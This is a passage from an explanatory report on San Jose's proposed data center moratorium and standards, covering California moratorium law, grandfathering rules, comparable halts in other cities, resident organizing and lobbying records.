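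The required finding may be the hardest part to defend in court. The developer of what would be California's largest data center is challenging Imperial County's moratorium, according to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The developer argues that community opposition alone is not a current and immediate threat. At a hearing on 28 July 2026, the court pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" behind its moratorium.

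San Jose would have difficulty answering the same question with the evidence so far. State reviewers found a low cancer risk from routine generator testing at Great Oaks, but no agency has modeled what would happen if several neighboring data centers ran their generators during the same power failure. The lack of modeling is a good reason for a study, but it does not prove an immediate threat.

The finding would be even harder to make if the council had just adopted standards that the mayor calls among the strictest anywhere. Councilmembers would have to explain why a project that met those standards still endangered the public, and which further rules the city was studying. They could more easily defend a short halt that ended when the standards took effect.

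In a 1999 case from San Juan Capistrano, a state appeals court ruled that section 65858 lets a city refuse to approve projects, but not refuse to process their applications. Oakley and Monterey Park both stopped processing applications, so developers could challenge that part of their halts.

A long moratorium might not delay San Jose's three downtown projects, which combine data centers with apartments. The law requires extra findings before a city can extend a moratorium that blocks projects with a significant amount of multifamily housing.

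### Eight votes or nine

San Jose has its own charter, a kind of local constitution that frees it from parts of state zoning law, but Section 65858 expressly includes charter cities. Other charter cities have followed the section's timetable. San Diego's council adopted a 45-day halt in October, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Oakland's council voted unanimously in November to extend an existing halt for ten months, according to Focal News' *Oakland City Council Extends Data Center Moratorium for 10 Months* (2026).

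San Jose may not plan to use the state law. The law's four-fifths requirement would take nine votes on the 11-member council, which includes the mayor, but Campos's moratorium needs only eight. The city would most likely rely on its own power to pass emergency ordinances, although a vacant seat would also lower the four-fifths threshold to eight.

If the moratorium passed with exactly eight votes, a developer might argue that the city needed nine. Even if all five sponsors of the November pause supported Campos's request, it would need three more votes to reach eight.

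### What the council adopted on 17 November

Mahan, Campos, David Cohen, Peter Ortiz and Domingo Candelas announced the pause in a joint memo on 12 November, five days before the vote. Mahan told KQED that the aim was to hold everyone "to the same high standards" and not let anyone rush in ahead of those standards.

News reports differ on the pause's legal form. KQED wrote before the vote that the pause would "effectively serve as a pledge" not to consider data centers until the council approved the standards. Focal News called the proposal an urgency ordinance, and Menconi reported that the council had "enacted a temporary ban".

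The pause seems more likely to be a pledge than a 45-day ordinance. KQED interviewed Mahan and described the memo directly, while Focal News often summarizes other outlets' reporting. The pause is also tied to the vote on the standards, but a 45-day ordinance would have run until 1 January 2027.

Campos's request also suggests that the pause was not adopted under section 65858. If it had been, the council could have extended it by ten and a half months. A second 45-day ordinance would have achieved little, because under the state law it would end when the first one did. This evidence is not conclusive, and the wording the council adopted would outweigh it.

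City staff can pause approvals for three weeks without an ordinance by keeping data centers off the hearing agenda, and a developer would struggle to force a decision that quickly. State law normally gives a city 60 days to decide on a project after finding it exempt from CEQA, or 180 days after certifying an environmental impact report. An informal pause that lasted a year could run past those deadlines, so a longer halt would need an ordinance.

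The pause covers approvals, so developers could probably still apply and staff could keep reviewing their plans. It is less clear whether the pause also covers large energy-use projects, such as Google's 250 MW site on Disk Drive, which the city does not count as a data center. Google hopes to start construction there in January 2027, so whether the pause covers such projects could matter more to Alviso than how long it lasts. Focal News reported that many critics want a moratorium to cover both kinds of project.

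The pause probably delayed few projects, if any. Ten data centers were under review in early December. If each took 18 months to get approved, as Great Oaks did, the city would approve one about every eight weeks. At that rate, a three-week pause would most likely delay none, while a year-long halt would delay six or seven.

If councilmembers sent the standards back to staff, the pause would presumably continue, since the sponsors tied it to approval.

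Focal News reported that the new standards would take effect immediately, which would be possible if the council adopted them as a policy or an urgency ordinance. If the council used an ordinary ordinance and held the second vote on 15 December, the standards would take effect on 14 January. Campos's moratorium would last until 22 January, just long enough to cover the wait. If the second vote were delayed until January, the council would have to extend the moratorium.

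### When a developer can build under the old rules

Grandfathering lets a project go ahead under the rules that applied before a change. In an August letter to councilmembers, Alice Kaufman of Green Foothills argued that without a moratorium the city was creating "a perverse incentive for developers to rush" their applications in, San José Spotlight reported.

In California, an application alone usually doesn't protect a developer from new rules. The main precedent for requiring a building permit and substantial work under it is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Avco had spent more than $2 million preparing land in Orange County for housing, and the county had approved its subdivision and grading. But the company had no building permits when new coastal rules took effect, so the court held that the new rules applied.

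A development agreement or a preliminary housing application can secure the old rules earlier, and so can a vesting tentative map if the developer is subdividing land. The map normally preserves the rules in force when its application is complete, but the city can still apply a new rule if it had already started the change and published notice of it by then.

For an ordinary data center, then, applying before the deadline would not be enough. The developer would have to get through environmental review and the permit hearing, obtain a building permit and start work before the standards took effect. Judging by past approvals, a developer who first proposed a new building in August 2026 had almost no chance of doing that by December.

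Kaufman's concern was still reasonable in August, because a city can exempt pending applications from new rules and San Jose had not yet decided how to treat them. If the final standards cover projects already under review, as the August proposal would, developers will gain much less by applying early.

The pace of applications is more consistent with Kaufman's prediction than the law is. From October 2024 to July 2026, developers applied for six data centers that were still under review or newly approved at the end of that period. Four more joined the review list in about the next four months, more than three times the earlier pace.

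That is weak evidence of a rush, because the numbers are small and the earlier count leaves out any applications that developers withdrew. Demand for AI computing and the promise of more power from PG&E could also explain the increase. But developers might hurry even without a guaranteed legal advantage, in the hope that the city would exempt pending projects.

A long discussion of a moratorium can also encourage developers to apply before it takes effect. In Seattle, Digital Realty applied for a data center 11 days before the council voted to pause new ones, GeekWire reported, and the mayor had first suggested a moratorium months earlier. Washington state generally judges a project under the rules in force when the developer files a complete building permit application, so developers have more reason to apply early there. The timing doesn't prove that Digital Realty applied for that reason,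 and it was unclear whether the moratorium could stop its project.

### The case for a longer moratorium

Supporters of a longer halt want it to end at different points. In April, the Sierra Club and four other groups asked San Jose to stop processing data center proposals until it had completed "robust, equitable, and inclusive community outreach". In December, Mani Bekele of Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action wanted a moratorium until "much stronger standards" were in place, according to Focal News. Other critics want to wait for the study of cumulative health effects.

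State law sets fixed terms for moratoriums, so the council could not adopt one that lasted until a study ended. The table shows how long a halt beginning on 8 December could last and what the city might complete in that time.

| Term | Would end | What the city might complete |
|---|---|---|
| First 45 days | 22 January 2027 | The final steps to put the standards into effect |
| First extension | December 2027 | A small study based on developers' existing models, and stricter standards |
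| Second extension | December 2028 | A full environmental report, if it took less than two years |

The study is the best reason for a long halt, because it could still influence most of the decisions on Alviso. But a full report could take as long as three years, and a moratorium can last only two.

The council could also delay the largest proposal by waiting for a study before approving Prologis's lease, which it could do without finding an immediate threat. A moratorium would make more difference for privately owned sites, where the city does not control the land.

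The need for more outreach is a weaker reason for a halt than it was in April. Mahan said in December that city staff had spent more than six months on the standards and held over 50 community meetings. Residents who say the city ignored their comments want changes to the text, which more meetings alone would not provide. The council could respond by publishing its answer to each main request and allowing time for another draft.

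Linda Hutchins-Knowles, whose group Mothers Out Front signed the April letter, wants the standards to be binding. A moratorium would give the council time to tighten loose wording before another developer got a permit. The council could instead adopt the standards now and tighten them later.

The risk is that the city would approve some projects in the meantime. If it approved one every eight weeks, about three would get through during a six-month delay. The city could limit that risk by making the most important measures conditions of each permit.

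Kaufman also sees a moratorium as a way to show worried residents that the city takes them seriously. The November pause did little to convince them, since residents marched for a longer halt less than three weeks after the council adopted it. A longer one might build more trust, but probably only if residents saw their concerns reflected in the rules that followed.

### The case against a longer moratorium

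City officials argued in August that approvals take too long for a moratorium to make much difference. Kaufman answered that if they were right, a pause "shouldn't be a hardship". But Cohen warned that an immediate moratorium could cause major economic disruption.

The city's two arguments are hard to fully reconcile. If no project is close to approval, a short halt to approvals should do developers very little harm. Cohen's warning makes more sense if the city also stops processing applications, as the April letter requested.

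The developer of the proposed data center on Silver Creek Valley Road applied in July 2026. At the pace of STACK's and Equinix's projects, it could be ready for approval between October 2027 and January 2028. If the city stopped only approvals until December 2027 and staff kept working, the project would be delayed by two months at most. If staff stopped work for the whole year, the delay would be about a year.

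Projects near the end of their reviews would lose more under either kind of halt. By late July, Microsoft had waited 44 months for a decision on Orchard Parkway. Another year could be expensive for a developer that had bought land, ordered equipment or reserved power. The city would probably not have to compensate developers for that loss. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that moratoriums totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

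The city could lose tax revenue too, roughly $3 million to $7 million for each large data center that opened a year late. But sites that depend on the new transmission lines may have to wait until late 2028 for power anyway, so a moratorium that ended before then might not delay their opening.

Cohen also told San José Spotlight that local developers "want to use the latest and cleanest technology". Cleaner equipment would reduce the harm from each site, but residents want the study to measure how several sites together affect the same neighborhood.

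Khara Boender, a spokesperson for the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, told San José Spotlight that moratoriums discourage investment and suggest a community is "closed for business". The coalition would prefer that cities work with the industry to write reasonable rules.

A moratorium does not rule that out, since cities usually adopt one to gain time to write rules. WilmerHale notes that many cities and counties lift their moratoriums or let them lapse once permanent standards are in place. The firm suggests that those standards may matter more to a project than the pause. Still, developers have some reason to be nervous, because Monterey Park's 45-day halt led to a permanent ban.

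Mahan's main objection is that refusing data centers would push jobs and industries to "states with fewer environmental safeguards". Developers already build mostly in other states. California has about 5% of the country's data center capacity, and GovTech reports that this could fall to 1% if projects planned elsewhere go ahead. Industry experts blame high electricity prices and long waits for power, and a moratorium would be another obstacle.

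Mahan has a better case on pollution. If a developer moved a project from San Jose to a region that burns a lot of coal, the power plants supplying it would probably cause more harm. The move could be bad for the country but still benefit people in Alviso, who would avoid the generators and noise.

San Jose also has more demand than most places. GovTech reported that PG&E had received applications for 7.2 GW of data centers by April 2026, most of it in the San Jose area. Some developers might leave during a moratorium, but others would probably still want the power. A long halt with no clear end would be riskier for the city than one with a published schedule.

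### Halts in other California cities

The closest parallels differ in how long they last, what they stop and how many projects they affect.

| City | First vote in 2026 | Length | What stopped | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park | 21 January | 45 days, then extended to 21 January 2027 | Processing of pending applications and acceptance of new ones | Permanent ban adopted |
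| Oakley | 14 April | 45 days, with another urgency ordinance on 12 May | Acceptance, processing and approval of applications | New zoning rules due by the end of the year |
| Gilroy | 14 September | 45 days at first, if the city used section 65858 | New data center development | New standards planned |
| San Diego | 27 October | 45 days | Permits, approvals and development | Due to expire around 11 December unless extended |
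| San Jose | 17 November | About three weeks | Approvals | Vote on standards due on 8 December |

Monterey Park went furthest. Its halt began in Saturn Park, where a developer had proposed a data center of about 50 MW with 14 diesel generators, according to *California Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local halts. In March the council extended the halt citywide, covering both pending and new applications (City of Monterey Park, *MORATORIUM PROHIBITING PENDING AND NEW DATA CENTERS*, 2026). The council banned data centers permanently on 20 April and put a companion measure on the June ballot. Governing (2026) reported that voters also rejected data centers.

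How a project was defined mattered in Monterey Park, as it does for Google's project in San Jose. Under 2024 rules, staff could approve a "data processing facility" in Saturn Park without a discretionary decision if it met fixed standards. A "data center," however, needed an environmental review and a development agreement approved by the council, according to City Council Transcripts (2026). A moratorium that covers only one label may still allow a similar building under another.

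In Oakley, the developer of the Bridgehead Industrial Project had already dropped its data center plan after public opposition. The city's code did not define or regulate data centers, so officials adopted the halt while they decided how it should. NoticeRegistry's *Ordinance — 3231 Main Street, Oakley, CA* lists the second urgency ordinance, which probably extended the halt because the first term was about to expire.

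Gilroy's city council voted unanimously for a temporary ban on new data centers. *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the council acted after the city's approval process allowed an Amazon data center without public input. *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers* (Gilroy Dispatch, 2026) says the city will use the time to decide where data centers can go and how they must operate.

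San Diego moved even faster. Its council unanimously passed a moratorium a week after a developer suggested a data center on a Navy site near Old Town, KESQ reported. Mayor Todd Gloria called the vote a "ratification," according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026), so the halt may have begun before the council met.

A moratorium does not always lead to new rules quickly. Montebello, near Monterey Park, adopted a 45-day moratorium in February, though it had no known data center project. The moratorium appears to have lapsed in late March, and *California Moratoria* found no extension or replacement by the end of April.

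A moratorium is easier to adopt in a city with one proposal, or none, than in San Jose, which has ten data centers under review and expects millions of dollars in taxes from them. San Jose also spent five months on its standards before it paused approvals, while the other cities stopped projects first and then began writing rules.

That order let at least one project through. If the city had adopted a 45-day moratorium on 10 June, when the committee ordered the standards, the moratorium would still have been in force when the city approved Holger Way.

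## How residents organized and how companies and unions lobbied

In April, residents first asked San Jose to pause data centers, almost seven months before the council did so. They started with letters and testimony, and by the end of the year they were holding town halls and marching. Developers and unions relied more on meetings with officials. KQED reviewed the city's lobbying records and found that in the second half of 2026, lobbyists talked to city officials about data centers and other large energy projects more than about any other subject.

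### The coalition and its allies

People Over Data Centers wants a moratorium, more community involvement, and studies of the cumulative effects on health and the environment. Its lead group, Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action, is a youth-led nonprofit that works on climate education and policy.

That group and another member, Mothers Out Front, had been more specific in April, in the joint letter that Sierra Club published. With three other groups, they asked the city to:

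- stop processing data center proposals, and related planning work, until it had finished its community outreach;
- hold that outreach in several languages, in every neighborhood where someone had proposed or planned a data center;
- analyze the health, financial and environmental effects of all 34 projects in its pipeline, both separately and together;
- carry out a thorough CEQA review of each project, even where state law did not require one.

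The groups added that communities "deserve the right to say no to data centers". California law gives neighbors a hearing and a chance to sue, but no veto. Within three months of the demand for CEQA reviews, the city approved the Holger Way data center under an exemption.

The Sierra Club's Loma Prieta chapter and Green Foothills also signed the April letter. Neither is among the coalition's reported members, but both have campaigned alongside it for a halt.

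In August, Green Foothills asked supporters to attend the city's first listening session and to message the city through an online form. The group wanted the city to stop accepting and processing applications until the council approved the standards, according to its *Ask San Jose to Pause New Data Centers*. The November pause also lasts until the council approves the standards, but it covers only approvals, so Green Foothills got part of what it had asked for.

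The Sierra Club's chapter wants a moratorium specifically on AI data centers. The city would struggle to apply one, because developers don't have to tell it which data centers will serve AI. Chapter staff have attended protests, worked with neighborhood groups, and joined residents in opposing the rezoning of former IBM land to allow data centers. In September, the Sierra Club wrote that the council had gone ahead with the rezoning while city staff were still drafting the standards.

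| Group | Relation to the coalition | Halt it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action | Leads it | Until the city has much stronger standards |
| Mothers Out Front | Member | Long enough to study cumulative impacts, involve residents and strengthen the standards |
| Alviso in Action | Member | Long enough for residents to analyze the standards and take part |
| Sierra Club's local chapter | Signed the April letter with two members | A moratorium on AI data centers |
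| Green Foothills | Signed the April letter with two members | Until the council approves the standards |

Ellina Yin of Dreaming Collaborative also helps lead a separate grassroots coalition, I Love San Jose. In *Data Center Resistance Activist 12 Step Handbook*, Puri (2026) presented Yin's organizing plan as a model for activists elsewhere and wrote that San Jose had approved 1.6 million square feet of data centers "with almost no public process". That is wrong about the procedure, since the state conducted a long review of Great Oaks, but closer to the truth about participation, since very few people commented in that review.

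### From testimony to a march

Yin organized much of the first protest. Before the council's policy session on 21 April, Yin led a letter-writing campaign and started a petition that gathered more than 800 signatures, San José Spotlight reported. Yin said many residents felt blindsided by the speed of the city's plans.

City officials replied at the session that San Jose's proposed data centers were far smaller than the ones causing alarm elsewhere. Councilmember Peter Ortiz said the council had to take seriously any revenue that might prevent cuts to city services, but also that residents were raising "real and legitimate concerns". Within weeks, Ortiz joined Mahan and two other councilmembers in proposing the standards.

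| Date | Event | Reported turnout | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | Testimony at a council policy session | No count of speakers | Began work on standards in May, which a committee ordered in June |
| August | Testimony to the Rules and Open Government Committee | "A series of speakers" | Advanced community benefits and a plan to cover pending projects |
| 19 August | City listening session | No count | Held more meetings, with no sign of a moratorium |
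| 15 October | Community meeting at City Hall | Hundreds | Five council members proposed a pause four weeks later |
| 15 and 16 November | Coalition town halls in Districts 6 and 4 | No count | Adopted the pause on 17 November |
| 5 December | March to Great Oaks | Dozens | The city released Campos's moratorium request two days later |

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign influenced the council. Menconi reported that the council adopted the pause "in the face of growing public pressure". The October meeting is the most likely turning point, since city officials had resisted a halt in June and August and five council members proposed one in November. But other California cities were adopting moratoriums in the same months, and San Jose's vote on the standards was approaching, which made a short pause easier to accept. The town halls can't have prompted the proposal,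 because the sponsors had announced it three days before the first one.

#### Testimony

Testifying is the simplest way to put an objection on the record, but the format frustrated many residents. Speakers at recent council meetings on data centers have had one minute each. Irene Manzo Jacobs, who lives near Great Oaks, has seen officials cut off several people, many of them elderly. "They cut the mic because they speak slowly," Jacobs told The Santa Clara.

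The groups behind the April letter also complained that council meetings were often inaccessible to working people, because of their timing and because nobody could comment remotely. The council plans to vote on the standards at a meeting that starts at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday, so people who work regular hours will have the same difficulty.

#### The city's listening session and the October meeting

Mahan opened the 19 August session at City Hall by telling residents, "we are not here tonight to persuade you to be pro-data center". Sos reported that nearly everyone who spoke opposed more data centers. Parents talked about pollution near their children, and one speaker asked what would happen to the city in the "drought of the century". Another said a moratorium "would reassure the community that you're listening".

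Officials told the audience that they were not approving any projects that night and promised small working sessions and more public meetings, according to Govly. They did not indicate that they were considering a moratorium.

The largest reported crowd came to City Hall on 15 October. Gaines described hundreds of residents, faith leaders and youth activists, many of whom called for a halt to new development. Mahan defended the expansion of data centers that evening.

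#### Town halls

People Over Data Centers organized town halls in all of San Jose's council districts to inform residents and hear their concerns. The meetings provided some of the neighborhood outreach that two of the coalition's members had asked the city to do in April.

Councilmember Michael Mulcahy attended the District 6 town hall on Sunday, 15 November. He acknowledged receiving letters and emails in favor of a moratorium and said residents need not trust the city's process blindly but should "hold us to it". He did not explain why the city had ruled out a longer halt, and he left before residents commented, The Santa Clara reported.

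Alviso in Action held the District 4 meeting the next evening at the South Bay Yacht Club in Alviso. Organizers handed out a map of the data centers planned for the neighborhood. They had invited the district's councilmember, David Cohen, but he did not come. Organizers lost a chance to question him the night before the council voted on the pause, though he may have heard most of the arguments at an earlier listening session for Alviso.

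Linda Hutchins-Knowles of Mothers Out Front thought the pause was too short for a study or stronger standards. "So, they're just making it look like they're listening," she said of city officials.

#### The December march

Speakers at the 5 December march came from a wider range of groups than the coalition's core members, and included Reverend Matthew McHale, June Zhao of a service employees' union and Kamille Lang, who runs outreach and education at the nonprofit Climate Resilient Communities. State Assemblymember Ash Kalra urged the city to slow its approvals and asked why there was "an urgency to get this done" before the studies. Kalra has no vote on the council, but a state legislator's support makes the campaign harder to dismiss as a neighborhood complaint.

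Focal News reported that dozens of people marched, far fewer than the hundreds who attended the October event. The lower turnout is weak evidence that opposition is fading, because the October event was an official meeting at City Hall that the mayor attended, while the march took place on a Saturday in one part of the city. Some opponents may also have skipped the march because they planned to attend the council meeting three days later.

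Campos's request for a 45-day moratorium became public the following Monday. The march may not have prompted it, since a council member usually needs several days to draft such a request and consult the city's lawyers, and Campos had already co-sponsored the November pause.

### More than 50 meetings and a disputed draft

Mahan has answered complaints about public involvement by citing the more than 50 community meetings that city staff held while preparing the standards. That is about two meetings a week over roughly six months.

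City staff began by meeting stakeholders individually, and then scheduled public listening sessions, small working sessions and roundtables, according to San Jose Inside's *City of San José Invites Residents to Help Regulate Data Center Development*. The list of participants included developers and labor groups as well as residents and environmental advocates. If Mahan's total of 50 includes all of these meetings, many may have been small or closed to the general public. City staff should be able to settle this with a list of each meeting's date, neighborhood and attendance.

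Marcos Espinoza of Alviso in Action and other organizers complain mainly about results. The draft meets some of residents' smaller requests but neither of the two largest, a long moratorium and a cumulative study. More meetings would not have satisfied people who came mainly to ask for those two things.

Espinoza also told The Santa Clara that residents needed more time to analyze the standards. By the day of the march, they had had about seven weeks to read a public draft and less than three to consider the Planning Commission's recommendation on who should approve projects. Seven weeks is enough time for an organized group to read the main rules, but volunteers who want expert advice on noise or wastewater limits may need longer.

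Deborah York, the Alviso resident who wants a cumulative study, said officials "put on a show" of writing standards after they saw that residents were upset. Work on the standards did begin soon after the April protest, but that could equally be evidence that officials respond to protest. The limits the council adopts matter more to people near a data center than officials' motives do.

The deeper problem may be that consultation starts too late. In April, Espinoza complained that the city had not contacted any residents about Prologis's plan for the land beside the wastewater plant. The council had agreed five months earlier to negotiate only with that company. Erica Garaffo of the City Manager's Office replied, "There are currently no official plans to give input on." Organizers feared that by the time the city had a plan to show them, the project would be too far along to change.

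Both positions are understandable. Residents can't say much about noise from a building nobody has designed, but they could have commented on whether the public should lease the land for data centers at all and what the lease should require.

### What the lobbying records contain

Lobbyists had 264 contacts with San Jose officials about data centers or large power projects from 28 June to 28 November, according to Focal News' account of the records. That was nearly 38% of all lobbyist contacts in the period. Housing developments accounted for 193 contacts, or about 28%.

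Data center lobbying averaged about 12 contacts a week. Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda received the most, with 32. Vincent Rocha, who advises Mayor Mahan, had 24, while Mahan and David Cohen had 14 each. Rocha's total suggests that lobbyists approached the mayor's office more often than Mahan's own count indicates.

| Who lobbied | Whom they met | Reported subject | What the city still has to decide |
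|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mahan and councilmembers, several times | Its 250 MW project in Alviso | The permit, and how the standards apply to it |
| Prologis | Pineda, in more than a dozen meetings and calls | Data centers in North and South San Jose | The lease beside the wastewater plant, and later permits |
| South Bay Labor Council | Mahan and nine councilmembers | Data centers and local hiring | The labor rules in the standards |

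KQED reported that data center backers wanted officials to tailor "regulations or approvals in their favor". The reported meeting topics are less specific, so it is unclear which changes Google or Prologis requested.

Google had good reason to watch the standards closely, since they would probably cover its project. A delay, a strict noise limit or a fee based on power use could cost the company money.

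Prologis's contacts with Pineda are easier to explain, because the company is negotiating a lease with the city and would have to talk to the official in charge of data center programs even if San Jose had never proposed any standards. The records mention data center plans in the south of the city as well as the campus near Alviso.

In April, the city told Alviso residents that it was too early for them to comment on one of Prologis's projects. Prologis later had more than a dozen conversations about its projects with a senior official in five months. The city needs to negotiate a lease in private, but it could have asked residents at the same time what they wanted from the lease.

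Utilities and technology firms were also spending millions of dollars to influence state officials in August, while several data center bills moved through the legislature, according to *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash* (Holtzclaw, 2026). California later adopted seven laws on data centers despite the lobbying, although lobbyists may have weakened some of the bills.

### Unions on both sides

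San Jose's council, which will vote on the standards, has 11 members including the mayor. Jean Cohen, who directs the South Bay Labor Council, a federation of local unions, met 10 of them.

The labor rules are also the clearest case of the proposed standards changing in a way that a lobbying group favored. The committee's June instructions to staff did not mention labor, but by November Mahan was promising to require union labor. The Labor Council's reported lobbying subject was local hiring, a slightly different goal, since a union contractor can bring in workers from outside San Jose. Its affiliated unions would presumably welcome both.

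Lobbying may not have been the only reason for the change. Labor standards also came up in public at the 19 August session, and Mahan may have wanted union support for the whole package. Dated copies of each draft would show whether the union rule appeared before or after the meetings with Jean Cohen.

Construction unions gain work from every new data center, but service workers have less to gain because the sites employ few people once they open. That may help explain why a speaker from a service employees' union joined the December march, though one speaker's presence doesn't show where the whole union stands. Focal News reported that some marchers wanted a halt until the city had stronger labor and environmental standards, so a union member could support both the march and the Labor Council's efforts.

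### What the number of contacts can show

The count is good evidence of how much companies and unions cared about the issue and which officials they thought were worth persuading, but much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

A contact can be a long meeting or a short phone call. Staff were writing the standards during almost exactly these five months, so a surge was predictable. A comparison with the first half of 2026 would show how large the surge was. Some contacts, including many of Prologis's, were probably about ordinary project business.

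Lobbying rules mostly apply to people who are paid to influence officials. Alviso in Action's volunteers could have met David Cohen several times without adding to the count of 264 contacts, which may also include some by paid staff of environmental groups. The count therefore doesn't measure how much more access developers had than residents.

Officials' contacts with lobbyists also don't reliably predict their decisions. Mahan and David Cohen each had 14 contacts, yet both sponsored the November pause despite the industry trade group's public opposition to moratoriums. This is some evidence that lobbyists didn't control the outcome, but not strong evidence, because such a short pause may have harmed developers very little.

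A better test would compare what each side asked for with how the text changed. Suppose an early draft capped nighttime noise at 45 decibels, a developer's lobbyist met with officials the following week, and the next draft raised the cap to 55. That sequence would be worth investigating even if the records showed only one contact. Forty contacts followed by no change would suggest that the lobbying had failed or that the developer was already satisfied with the draft.

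Mahan defends the meetings by saying that environmental and labor groups also need access to staff to raise technical concerns. Mahan said officials should record their meetings because "people need to know who we're meeting with at all times". The defense of meeting with lobbyists is reasonable, since engineers at Google or Prologis know things about cooling and backup power that city staff need to learn before they can write workable rules.

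Davina Hurt, who directs government ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, is more cautious. Hurt said residents should be able to see "who was in the room and why", and officials should weigh the substance of what people tell them, regardless of the number of meetings or the money behind them. Hurt also asked officials to consider how a private half-hour meeting looks to residents who get three minutes at a public one. Under the one-minute limit Jacobs described, 30 residents could speak in the time one lobbyist gets in such a private meeting.

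Publishing the calendar would meet only part of Hurt's standard. From an entry like "Google, 30 minutes", residents could learn who attended the meeting but little about why. Officials could add a sentence on what the visitor requested and attach any wording the visitor proposed. Residents could then check whether that wording appears in the next draft.

### The claim about campaign donors

Some critics see a financial motive behind Mahan's support for data centers. The headline of Brammer's opinion piece accuses the mayor of selling out the city "to his corporate donors".

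The accusation remains unproven. The 264 contacts neither support nor refute it, because they were meetings rather than donations. The evidence would have to come from campaign finance reports, in which California candidates name everyone who gives them $100 or more. A fair check would involve searching Mahan's city and state filings for donations from data center developers, their executives and lobbyists, and the unions that want labor rules, then comparing the dates of any donations with the mayor's decisions.

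Even then, the results could be hard to interpret. Google employs many people in the area, so a donation from one of its engineers is weak evidence of what the company wants. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Mahan has openly favored data centers under strict rules, so a developer might give money because of that position without having caused it.

California law generally bars a local official from taking part in a decision on a permit or contract if a party to it has given the official more than $500 in the previous 12 months, unless the official returns the money in time. The rule could apply if the council votes on Prologis's lease or hears an appeal over Google's permit. It generally doesn't cover votes on rules for a whole industry, so a developer's donation would probably not stop Mahan from voting on the standards.

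### What most residents think

There appears to be no public poll of San Jose residents on data centers. Mojadad (2026), in *Model or Cautionary Tale?*, describes national opinion of AI data centers as overwhelmingly negative. Holtzclaw reported in August that polls showed voters turning sharply against them.

Most San Jose residents may well feel the same way, but national polls don't reliably show what they want the council to do. Someone who dislikes data centers in general can still accept one that runs quietly and pays for city services. San Jose also has many technology workers, whose views may differ from those of voters elsewhere.

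The campaign's own numbers don't show what most of the city's million residents think. More than 800 people signed Yin's petition, less than 0.1% of the population, and they did so in April, before most of the protests and news coverage. The hundreds who came to City Hall in October cared enough to give up an evening. Such turnouts are a good measure of how strongly opponents feel, and councilmembers have reason to take that seriously.

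A useful local poll would ask people to choose among the options before the council: the proposed standards alone, the standards with a 45-day moratorium, or a longer halt while researchers study the cumulative effects. It would also need enough respondents from Alviso to report their answers separately. The neighborhood has only about 2,000 of the city's million residents, so an ordinary citywide sample of 1,000 would include one or two of them.
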